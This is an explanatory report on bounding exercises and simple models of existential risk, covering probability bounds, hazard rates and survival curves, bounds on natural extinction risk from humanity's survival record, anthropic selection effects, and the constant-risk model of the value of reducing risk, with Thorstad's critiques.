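# Bounding exercises for existential risk: when simple models give the same qualitative results as richer ones

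## What is a bounding exercise, and what goes into a simple model of catastrophic risk?

A bounding exercise is a calculation meant to show, under stated assumptions, that a quantity lies above or below some value, without estimating it exactly. In the study of existential risk, the quantity is usually the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It can also be something that depends on that chance, such as civilisation's expected lifespan or the value of making the next century safer.

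Philosophers and economists who study existential risk often use very simple models, some with only one or two numbers, partly because they lack data. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, said in an interview with Fitch that estimating a 1% chance accurately might take a thousand trials. Nobody can run those trials for human extinction. A detailed model would need dozens of inputs that nobody has measured, so its output would look precise but depend on guesses. A simple model leaves out things that everyone knows matter. Adding them would change some of its conclusions but not others, and this report examines which ones would change.

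### Bounds, estimates and cautious guesses

Environmental regulation has the clearest vocabulary for this. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) glossary defines a bounding estimate of exposure to a pollutant as one that is higher than the exposure of the most exposed person in the population, or lower than that of the least exposed. It supports statements of the form "not greater than" or "less than". Unlike a best estimate, which is meant to match the true value and may be too high or too low, a bound is meant to err in a known direction.

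A confidence interval is something else again. A statistician computes it from a sample, by a procedure that would capture the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. So it needs a sample, and it has an error rate. A purely logical bound has no error rate: if the assumptions are true, the value cannot lie outside. If they are false, the bound gives no protection at all, however wide it looks. (Some bounding exercises do start from data, and their bounds then carry an error rate too.)

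A bound is most easily confused with a guess that someone has raised to be on the safe side. EPA's "reasonable worst-case exposure" is a cautious figure that sits between the 90th and 98th percentiles of the population, so between 2% and 10% of people still face something worse. A bound lies outside the distribution, which is why EPA (2015) tells risk assessors not to describe bounding estimates as "high end" estimates. An analyst who doubles a number to be safe has a bound only if she can name assumptions under which the truth cannot exceed it.

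### A small bound, worked in full

Suppose that three dangers threaten humanity over the next century, and that their chances of causing a catastrophe are 10%, 5% and 3%. The usual way to estimate the chance that at least one of them does is to treat the dangers as independent and multiply the chances of escaping each: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.829, which leaves a total risk of 17.1%. But independence is a strong assumption and probably false. In the same interview, Ord gives the example of war between great powers, which makes several other dangers worse at once. He guessed that ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk.

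We can bound the total risk without assuming anything about how the dangers depend on each other. The total is at least 10% because the largest danger alone has a 10% chance of striking. It is exactly 10% if the two smaller dangers strike only in futures where the largest does too. The total is at most 10 + 5 + 3 = 18%, because adding the three figures counts every bad future at least once, and more than once where dangers coincide. It is exactly 18% if no two dangers ever coincide. The figure that assumes independence is close to the top of this range because small independent risks rarely coincide.

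A government that would pay for a safety programme if the total risk were above 5% can decide to pay using the bound alone, without modelling how wars, pandemics and the other dangers interact. If its cut-off were 20%, it could decide not to pay. With a cut-off of 15%, the bound isn't enough to decide, but the government at least knows that it should next study how strongly the dangers are correlated. If they share causes, so that escaping one makes escaping the others more likely, then the total risk is at most 17.1%.

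The floor and the ceiling rest on different assumptions. If the list omits a fourth danger, the floor of 10% still holds but the ceiling of 18% does not. The ceiling holds even if the three percentages are only upper limits, but then the floor fails. The range also depends on what the percentages mean. It applies when each one is the chance that a danger would cause extinction if the others left anyone alive. If each is instead the chance that a danger is the one that actually causes extinction, the total is exactly 18%, because humanity can go extinct only once and the three events are therefore mutually exclusive.

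A bound can be true but useless. With twelve dangers of 10% each, the same addition gives a ceiling of 120%, which excludes nothing. Any bound is useless for a decision whose cut-off falls inside the range it allows, though this is harder to notice when the bound is a tiny number. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines bounds that physicists put on the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, would destroy the Earth. It multiplies the bounds by a world population of about six billion. One of them, about one chance in 50 million over ten years, still allows up to 120 expected deaths. By the paper's standard, the risk would be negligible only if it were far below 1.6 in ten billion, the level at which about one death is expected. The true risk may have been zero, but the bound was too loose to show that it was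 negligible.

### Risk over time

The three-danger example treats a century as one block. To answer questions about the long-term future, we have to model how risk is spread over time. The models do this with methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they die or break.

The hazard rate, δ(t), is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival until then. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) points out that it is a rate, not a probability. It can therefore exceed 1, and a hazard of 2 per century leaves humanity about a 14% chance of surviving the century. The survival curve, S(t), is the probability of avoiding catastrophe up to time t. It starts at 1 and can never rise, whereas the hazard rate can rise or fall.

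Either one determines the other. Over a short time dt, the survival probability loses a fraction δ(t)dt of whatever remains of it, so dS/dt = −δ(t)S(t). Dividing both sides by S(t) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln S(t), and adding up from time 0, when S = 1, gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

The integral is the area under the hazard curve up to date t. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls the whole area, from now to the end of time, cumulative risk. If cumulative risk is X, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). X is not a probability, despite its name. A cumulative risk of 0.2 leaves an 82% chance of surviving for ever, and a cumulative risk of 1 still leaves 37%. The chance is zero only if X is infinite.

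When the hazard is constant, the formula reduces to S(t) = e^(−δt). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that this is the only survival curve without memory. Under it, a civilisation that has lasted ten thousand years has the same prospects as one that began yesterday. The constant-risk model, the starting point for much of this literature, makes the same assumption by giving every century an equal risk.

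Authors sometimes quote risk per year and sometimes per century. To survive a century, humanity must survive each of its hundred years, so a yearly risk p becomes a century risk of 1 − (1 − p)^100. At 0.2% a year, this is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%, rather than the 20% given by multiplying by 100.

| Risk per year | Yearly risk × 100 | True risk per century | Expected duration if the risk never changes |
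| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1.0% | about 10,000 years |
| 0.2% | 20% | 18.1% | about 500 years |
| 1% | 100% | 63.4% | about 100 years |
| 2% | 200% | 86.7% | about 50 years |

The second column is the same sum as in the three-danger example, with a hundred yearly dangers instead of three. The sum is always a valid upper bound, nearly exact for small risks but useless for large ones. Converting from centuries to years, a risk of one in six per century corresponds to about 0.18% a year.

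Expected duration, in the last column, is the average time until catastrophe, which equals the area under the survival curve. With a constant hazard it is 1/δ. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, works in whole centuries. He calculates the chance of surviving t centuries by multiplying together (1 − r) for each century's risk r, then adds up these chances for every t. If r is the same in every century, the sum is (1 − r)/r, which is 99 centuries for a risk of 1% and one century for a risk of 50%. At 1% a century, humanity has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 centuries. The average is higher because it includes much longer futures, each of them improbable.

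### State risk and transition risk

Two kinds of danger contribute differently to the hazard rate. The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

State risk is risk that builds up as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. An example in EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect asteroids.

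Transition risk, or step risk, is risk that the world incurs once, when it moves to a new technology or condition. The usual example is a dangerous experiment, which may go wrong when someone runs it. Delaying the experiment for ten years does not in itself make it safer.

On the hazard curve a state risk is a plateau, and its contribution to cumulative risk is its height times its length. A transition risk is a spike, and only the area of the spike counts: a one-off danger of 10% adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, whenever it comes. This is why the same policy can help with one kind and do nothing for the other. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses both kinds in a model of AI development. Slowing the research there spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk as it was. (Safety research done in the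 extra months can lower both.)

### The kinds of answer a simple model can give

A model with so few ingredients may give a qualitative result, which is a conclusion about sign, ranking, scaling, threshold or finiteness rather than a particular number. It cannot give a trustworthy figure for the chance of extinction.

The simplest qualitative result is the sign of an effect, meaning whether a change raises or lowers a quantity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and technology keeps advancing through every level. Faster progress means less time at each level, which reduces the area under the hazard curve. Speeding up therefore lowers cumulative risk if that risk is finite, and a temporary speed-up leaves it infinite if it was already infinite. In this model, acceleration never raises cumulative risk, and we can know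 this without knowing how dangerous any technology is.

A simple model can rank two options even when the level of risk is uncertain. For example, Sittler's formula can be used to compare halving this century's risk, with no effect afterwards, with cutting the risk in every century by a tenth. Halving this century's risk adds half a century to the expected duration, whatever the risk per century, r. The lasting cut adds 1/(9r) centuries, which is about 11 centuries when r is 1% and about 0.56 when r is 20%. Although the size of the gap depends heavily on r, the lasting cut adds more whenever r is below about 22%, and halving this century's risk adds more above that. Someone who is sure only that r is under 20% can therefore still rank the two.

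Scaling is how one quantity changes in proportion to another. If the hazard δ is constant, the expected duration is 1/δ, so permanently cutting the hazard tenfold makes the expected duration ten times longer, whatever the hazard's starting level.

Suppose that population grows by a fraction p each century while extinction risk per century stays at r. The expected population is then multiplied by (1 − r)(1 + p) each century, and Sittler's threshold is where this factor equals 1. To reach it, population would have to double every century if the risk were 50%, or grow by about 11% if the risk were 10%. Above the threshold, each century matters more in expectation than the one before, and below it, each matters less. Sittler adds that exponential growth cannot continue forever, because a civilisation spreading through space can at best grow with the cube of time. Any constant risk, however small,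 eventually outweighs growth of that kind.

The last sort of result is about whether a quantity is finite or infinite. A constant yearly risk adds up to an infinite total over time, so catastrophe is eventually certain. *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that lasting forever is mathematically possible if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough, and it measures the total danger in "years at risk". If the risk falls by 1% every year, the infinite future contains as much risk as 100 years at the present level. Starting from 0.2% a year, that leaves an 82% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

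The hazard has to fall fast enough, because even one that falls all the way towards zero can still make catastrophe certain. Let t be time in centuries, and suppose the hazard again starts at 0.2 per century. If it falls as 0.2/(1 + t)², cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance of surviving for ever is again 82%. If it falls as 0.2/(1 + t), cumulative risk is infinite. The survival curve is then (1 + t)^(−0.2), which is still at 25% after a thousand centuries and 4% after a billion years, but keeps falling towards zero. The expected duration is also infinite, although catastrophe is certain, because the survival curve falls so slowly that the area under it never stops growing. In the first century the two hazards imply risks of about 10% and 13%, a difference well within the disagreement among people who estimate such risks.

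## What can humanity's survival so far tell us about natural extinction risk?

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, bound the natural risk of extinction using the length of time that humanity has already survived. A high natural risk from any source, known or unknown, would probably have ended the species by now. We could also list the natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and add up their probabilities, as in the three-danger example, but that ceiling fails if the list omits a hazard that nobody has discovered.

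### From 200,000 years to a bound

The model has one unknown, a constant natural extinction rate μ per year. The chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), the constant-hazard formula from the previous section. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 195,000 years ago, so t is roughly 200,000.

For any proposed μ, we can calculate how probable it was that humanity would last this long. This probability is called the likelihood of μ, and if it is tiny, we reject that μ. To find the rate at which the likelihood equals some small number L, we solve e^(−μt) = L, which gives

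μ = ln(1/L) / t.

If L is one in a million, ln(1/L) is about 13.8, and 13.8/200,000 is 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. If L is 10%, ln(1/L) is about 2.3, and the rate is 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. (Strictly, the paper divides each likelihood by that of a baseline rate of one in 100 million a year. Humanity would have had a 99.8% chance of surviving at the baseline rate, so the division makes almost no difference.)

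The same formula works for longer records:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk at which the likelihood is 10% | Yearly risk at which the likelihood is one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, an older Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
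| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A record ten times as long makes the bound ten times tighter. Demanding more confidence by lowering the likelihood threshold from 10% to one in a million loosens the bound only sixfold, because the probability of survival falls exponentially as the extinction rate rises. Even the loosest bound in the table, 1 in 14,000 a year, is only about 0.7% a century.

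The 1 in 870,000 figure needs more care than the others. *Homo* has included several species, most of which died out, and a genus survives as long as one of its species does. The two-million-year record of *Homo* therefore bounds the extinction risk to the whole genus, which may have been lower than the risk to any one species.

A likelihood of one in a million also doesn't mean the true rate has a one-in-a-million chance of being higher. Thomas (2024) notes of the bound, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, that someone who began with a strong enough belief in high rates could still believe in them afterwards. Suppose she thought a rate of 1 in 14,000 was a thousand times more probable than a rate near zero. The survival record favours the near-zero rate by a million to one, so she should now think that rate a thousand times more probable. But if her favoured rate was 1 in 87,000, the record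 counts against it by only ten to one, and she should still prefer it by a hundred to one. The 1 in 87,000 bound is therefore fairly modest, since at exactly that rate one species in ten would last as long as ours has.

### No floor, and only old risks

The likelihood of surviving t years at an annual extinction rate μ is e^(−μt), which is highest when μ is zero. Humanity's survival so far therefore can't show that natural risk is above any given level. At a risk of one in a million a year, humanity would have had an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at one in a billion, a 99.98% chance. Survival was likely at both rates, although one is a thousand times the other.

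Some statistical formulas turn a record without failures into a single estimate. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2022) uses 1/(3n), where n is the number of periods without a failure. For 200,000 years, this gives about two in a million a year, which is consistent with the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 and well below it. But the estimate depends on a convention (a similar formula uses 2.5 instead of 3), and it would not become a lower bound on the risk however long humanity survived.

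Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend the assumption of a constant extinction rate with fossil evidence that groups of species die out at roughly constant rates, but they also show that the bound hardly depends on it. If the rate has varied, the same calculation bounds its average over the whole period. This also bounds the area under the past hazard curve, because humanity would have had less than a 10% chance of surviving if that area had been more than 2.3.

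The bound does depend on today's risk being no higher than the past average. If a larger population and better technology have made natural hazards less deadly, the bound still holds, and today's risk is further below it. The bound does not apply to new risks. A danger of 1% a year that began 80 years ago would have added only 0.8 to the area, and humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving it to date.

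So the long record is almost no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. Applying the formula to those eight decades rules out an extinction risk above about 3% a year, at the 10% level. That bound is loose because the record is short, so it isn't evidence that the risk is high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues need other evidence to argue that human-made risks exceed natural ones, and they admit that it is far more speculative. For example, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk.

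### Only survivors can look back

A more serious worry is that humanity's long survival is no evidence of safety, because humanity could not have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that even if cosmic disasters typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had escaped.

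Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) quantify the effect with a toy model in *Anthropic Shadow*. In the model, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Observers exist afterwards in 55% of possible histories, because 50% have no eruption and 5% have an eruption that humanity survives. Only one in eleven of these histories contains an eruption, so observers who estimated the risk from the frequency in their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor increases with the lethality of the event and is infinite for an event that nobody could survive.

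Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how far this could distort their bound by adding a second unknown, the time a species needs before it can study its own past. They calculate the likelihood of each extinction rate given that humanity got that far. In the simplest version, science develops by chance at a constant rate. The likelihood stays at e^(−μt) if this step is fast, but rises to (1 + μt)e^(−μt) if it is extremely slow. In the slow case, the bounds loosen from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

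The distortion stays small because a high extinction rate gives species little time to develop science. If species typically lasted 1,000 years and needed a million years on average to develop science, a few would still develop it before dying out. But nearly all of those would do so unusually early and have a survival record of about 1,000 years, so a record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising.

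This defence fails if science cannot develop early. Suppose it always takes exactly τ years. Then the first τ years of the record provide no evidence about the extinction rate, and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)). If τ is 190,000 years, only 10,000 years of evidence remain, and the 10% bound loosens to about 1 in 4,300 a year. If τ is 200,000 years, there is no bound.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed delay before science arises is implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of lasting 200,000 years, and they see no reason to allow for that much luck in survival but none in how quickly science arises. They also tried less rigid models, in which science needs many steps or becomes more probable with time. In these models, a 200,000-year record was typical at their loosest bound only if science had less than a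 one-in-a-trillion chance of arising within 10,000 years. Archaeological evidence suggests more variation than that, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas argues that no correction is needed. We know that humanity has survived for t years and developed science in that time. The probability of both is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a species that survives t years develops science by then. This chance is the same for every extinction rate μ, so it does not affect the comparison between rates, and the original bound stands. The corrected calculation gives a different result because it assumes that humanity lasted long enough to develop science, and so leaves out the evidence this survival provides for a low extinction rate.

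Thomas imagines a Martian whose existence never depended on events on Earth. She reads the same fossil record and has no reason to correct for selection. A human who knows everything she knows about Earth has the same evidence about the extinction rate. Thomas responds similarly to the factor of 5.5. If we already knew the chance of an eruption, we should expect survivors to have seen fewer eruptions than that chance implies. When we don't know it, long survival also suggests that the chance is low, and the two effects cancel.

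As Thomas acknowledges, this reply depends on a disputed principle about how to reason when a chance event affects how many people exist. But to overturn the bound, a critic would have to both reject his argument and believe that science had almost no chance of arising early.

Tegmark and Bostrom designed a bound to be unaffected by survivors' luck. It uses the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, since few regions of space would stay intact for long. The Earth's late formation rules out, at 95% confidence, an average interval of less than 2.5 billion years between such disasters. Thomas calculates that the uncorrected survival argument gives a bound of 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level. The two bounds therefore differ by less than a factor of two.

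Tegmark and Bostrom's bound covers only events that would permanently sterilise a planet and are unrelated to human activity, but it also helps with the particle-accelerator problem in the previous section. According to a safety report they cite, natural collisions would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, so they put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion a year. Over ten years, that limit is one in 100 billion, about a sixteenth of the risk at which the expected number of deaths is one.

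### Other species and known hazards

Fossils of other species provide a check that depends much less on our own luck, because most of their extinctions did not affect whether humans would evolve. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. The typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The annual extinction rates implied by these figures are well below the bounds of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000. They give less support to the bound of 1 in 870,000, since the highest mammal rate is above it and the hominin rates are close to it.

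Unlike the survival record, the comparison also gives a rough idea of how large the natural risk might be. It is only rough because humans live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, which should make them harder to wipe out than most other mammals.

The frequency of known hazards provides a check on the bound. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years, both too rarely to contradict it. Supervolcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres are more frequent, happening once every 17,000 years by one estimate. If each one killed everybody, the tighter bound of one extinction in 87,000 years would be wrong. But people survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa did well before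 and after it. Most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time either, which makes it less likely that humans survived by luck.

### Does the record apply to modern civilisation?

Baum accepts that the risk to early humans was low, but objects that the harm from a natural hazard also depends on who is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. Asteroids and volcanoes have probably changed little in 200,000 years, but human society has changed enormously.

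Baum's clearest example is solar storms. A storm like that of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs, may occur every 100 to 500 years. For most of human history it would have harmed nobody, so surviving thousands of them is no evidence about what one would do to a civilisation that depends on electricity. Small asteroids are another example, because a government might mistake a future explosion for a nuclear attack. Baum cites seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor explosion prompted a military reaction.

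Disease is harder to classify. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, had already argued that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. A pathogen that once killed an isolated band and left no trace could now spread around the world through air travel, although modern medicine lowers the risk. Baum concludes that the record is compatible even with a high present risk of extinction from natural pandemics.

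Baum also argues that extinction is the wrong thing to count if a collapse of civilisation could do comparable damage to the long-term future. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. If we take modern industrial civilisation to be 200 years old, the formula rules out only a natural collapse risk above about 1.2% a year, at the 10% level. Baum says only that some of these risks may be large. He gives no total and doesn't claim that the true risk is anywhere near 1.2% a year.

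Much of this is compatible with the original paper. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and they mention both the misread asteroid and the disease spread by travel. They add that the bound is still useful for a natural risk that modern life has made worse. Anyone who thinks natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing extinction must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by 870 if the tightest bound is right. Most of the danger would then come from human circumstances.

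The disagreement is about how many hazards the bound still covers, and Baum has the stronger argument. A government deciding whether to protect its power grid against solar storms needs to know the risk to the grid, which it can't estimate from the survival of people who had no grid. The bound still applies in full only to hazards so severe that nothing about a society affects whether its people survive. The one known example is a nearby stellar explosion, with an estimated probability of three in a billion a year. Baum agrees that humanity's long survival is good evidence that any undiscovered hazards of this kind are very rare.

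## What does the constant-risk model show?

Humanity's survival record limits how large natural risk can be, but it says little about how much it would be worth to reduce the risks that people create. There is a quick answer to that question. Let R be the total risk that humanity ever fails to reach its full potential, and let A be the value of reaching it. The expected value of the future is then

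V = (1 − R)A,

and any cut in R is worth the size of the cut times A. Since A might stand for billions of years of human life, even a minute cut in R seems to be worth more than almost anything else a donor could pay for.

Sittler, following Ord, calls this the trivial model and finds it unhelpful. It makes no allowance for partial success, so if humanity flourished for 1,000 centuries and then died out short of its full potential, those centuries would count for nothing. R is also very hard to estimate, because it covers every danger in every future century, and it is harder still to say how much anyone today can change it. This makes it tempting to replace R with the risk of extinction this century, which people have at least tried to estimate.

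That error can be enormous. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and humanity needs 50 centuries to reach its full potential. The chance of reaching it is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. A programme that halves this century's risk, but doesn't change the risk in later centuries, raises the chance to about 1 in 62,000. R has fallen by roughly 2 in a million. Someone who took R to be this century's 20% would think it had fallen by 10 percentage points, and would overvalue the programme by a factor of more than 50,000.

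### Deriving the model

Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, proposed a model that treats each century separately. Sittler wrote it out at greater length from Ord's draft, and the philosopher David Thorstad then used the model to challenge much of the literature. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credited the model to both Ord and Sittler. Sittler, who now goes by Thomas Adamczewski, declined the credit in the comments on the EA Forum post of the same title, calling the model "definitely the work of Ord".

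The constant-risk model assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that each century carries the same risk, r. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

A century counts only if humanity reaches the end of it. We therefore get v from this century with probability 1 − r, from the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on:

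V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …].

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by (1 − r) turns each term into the one after it, which leaves the same list without its first term. So (1 − r)S = S − (1 − r), which rearranges to rS = 1 − r, and

V = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk stays at 20% per century, but 999 times as much if it stays at 0.1%.

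What is it worth to make this century safer? First we need the value of getting through it. At the end of the century, humanity has gained v and faces exactly the prospects it faces today, which are worth V. Getting through is therefore worth v + V, and

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves every later century alone. The chance of getting through rises by fr, so the programme is worth

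fr × v/r = fv.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk, which is why halving this century's risk in the first section added half a century at any level.

| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.1% per century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the whole future | 4v | 999v |
| Value of getting through this century | 5v | 1,000v |
| Percentage points removed by halving this century's risk | 10 | 0.05 |
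| Value of halving this century's risk | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| Value of removing 0.1 percentage points | 0.005v | v |

Halving a high risk makes a big difference to whether humanity survives the century, but the survivors can expect only a short future. Halving a low risk hardly changes the chance of survival, but the future at stake is long. Sittler quotes Ord's remark that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes". If the risk is 200 times lower, the expected future is 200 times longer but halving the risk changes the chance of survival 200 times less, so the two effects cancel.

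The two r's cancel only because the model assumes that risk is the same in every century. The r that multiplies is this century's risk, which determines how many percentage points the programme removes, while the r that divides is the risk in later centuries, which determines how long the future is. These would be different numbers if, as the time of perils hypothesis claims, risk is high now and will soon be very low.

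### A fixed cut instead of a fraction

Halving a 20% risk may be much harder than halving a 2% risk, so perhaps we should compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. Thorstad considers this objection in *High risk, low reward*. If f now stands for a fixed amount subtracted from r, the chance of surviving the century rises by f and the gain is fv/r. A higher estimate of risk then weakens the case for reducing it by a given amount. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off a 20% risk is worth a hundredth as much as taking it off a 0.2% risk.

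Which measure is more realistic depends on how the cost of safety rises as risk falls. Sittler follows Ord in expecting the last few percentage points to be the hardest to remove, which favours measuring reductions as a fraction of the risk. This is plausible, but neither of them measures it. In this model, high risk makes a given budget more valuable only if the budget removes a larger fraction of a large risk than of a small one. That could happen if the risk were high because governments had neglected cheap precautions. The model can't rule this out because it doesn't include costs.

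### What Thorstad concludes from it

No reduction in this century's risk is worth more than v, the value of eliminating it altogether (f = 1). This cap also holds for cuts measured in percentage points, because the risk can't be cut by more than r.

*High risk, low reward* compares this result with two beliefs that people often hold together. Existential risk pessimism is the view that risk this century is very high, say 20%. Ord puts it at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100. The astronomical value thesis is that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. In the constant-risk model, pessimism does not support the thesis, and the thesis is false. An action that cut this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth a trillionth of a century. With ten billion people alive,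 a century contains about a trillion years of life. The action would therefore be worth about one year of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

Even with this cap, halving the risk is worth 500 billion years of life by the same count. Ord described the value of reducing existential risk in his model as "large, but not overwhelming". Sittler reports Ord's view that a gain of this size is in keeping with the sacrifices it might require, such as giving up new technologies or living under much heavier surveillance.

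A more general formula helps to show where the cap comes from. The mathematician David Holmes suggested it to Thorstad, who passed it on in the comments on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*:

gain = V × fr/(1 − r).

This result holds however risk and value change after this century, provided that the programme affects only this century's risk. Humanity has to survive this century to enjoy any of the value in V, so raising the chance of survival raises all of V in the same proportion. With r at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is always worth one fortieth of V, which is 0.1v if V is 4v, as before, but astronomical if V is astronomical. The cap therefore comes from the low value that the model gives to the whole future, and that value is low because the model assumes that the risk never changes.

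Economists make much the same assumption when they discount the future for the possibility that nobody will be alive. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that exponential discounting can come from individual mortality alone, and that a model with extinction risk gives the same form. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, calculates that if this rate never changes, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but a 99.3% chance of going extinct within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The reply accepts the first figure as reasonably plausible but rejects the others as far too pessimistic. It argues that some dangers are transition risks and that others may not exist at all. For example, whether superintelligent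 AI is possible is a single unknown fact that doesn't change from century to century.

### Published estimates that changed

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reworks several well-known calculations to include risk per century. The journal *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

Bostrom made one of the calculations in 2013, arguing that even on conservative assumptions, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. He assumed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is 10^−8, and multiplying that by 10^16 lives gives 10^8, or 100 million.

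This is the trivial model, with 10^16 lives as A, so the risk in it has to be R. Thorstad calculates that the risk per century must be no higher than about two in a million for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting those ten million centuries. That is some 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many people who worry about existential risk estimate for this century. A tiny reduction in R may therefore require a vast reduction in r.

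Ord disputed this in his comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* on the EA Forum. He replied that Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance, say one in a million, that risk will eventually fall that far, and that the programme under evaluation doesn't have to cause the fall. Such low risks occur in nature, since the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years.

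Ord is right that the programme need not bring about the whole fall. But the size of his small chance matters a great deal. If there is one chance in a million that the survivors of this century will last the billion years, then lowering R by 10^−8 (a millionth of a percentage point) means lowering this century's risk by a full percentage point, which would be a major achievement. If risk instead stays at 20% for ever, the formula fv/r values the same cut at 0.01 × 5, or 5% of a century, which is 50 million of Bostrom's lives. At one in a million, the billion-year future adds 100 million lives, roughly tripling the value of the cut. At one in a hundred, it would add a trillion, and the constant-risk figure would hardly matter. Ord's own best guess is much higher than one in a million.

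### Background risk

Thorstad's most detailed case is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. They assumed extinction would cause the loss of 10^16 life-years, equivalent to a population of ten billion surviving for another million years. They estimated the biological risk in three ways and, for each, divided the cost by the expected number of life-years saved.

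Their calculation has no other dangers in it. If something else is likely to kill everyone a few centuries later, preventing a biological catastrophe saves far less than a million years. Let b be the biological risk per century and r the total risk, including b. A permanent 1% cut in b lowers the total to r − 0.01b. Expected duration is 1/r − 1 centuries, so the cut adds

1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r = 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

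centuries, each containing a trillion life-years. If the cut lasts only for this century, it adds 0.01b/r centuries, which is the fixed-cut formula again.

The table gives the cost in dollars of each life-year saved. It recalculates every figure from these formulas.

| Biological risk per century | Original method | Total risk 20%, permanent cut | Total risk 20%, this century only | Total risk 1%, permanent cut | Total risk 1%, this century only |
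| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% to 2% | 0.125 to 0.50 | 50 to 200 | 250 to 1,000 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 25 to 50 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 36,000 to 100,000 | 18 to 50 | 1,800 to 5,000 |
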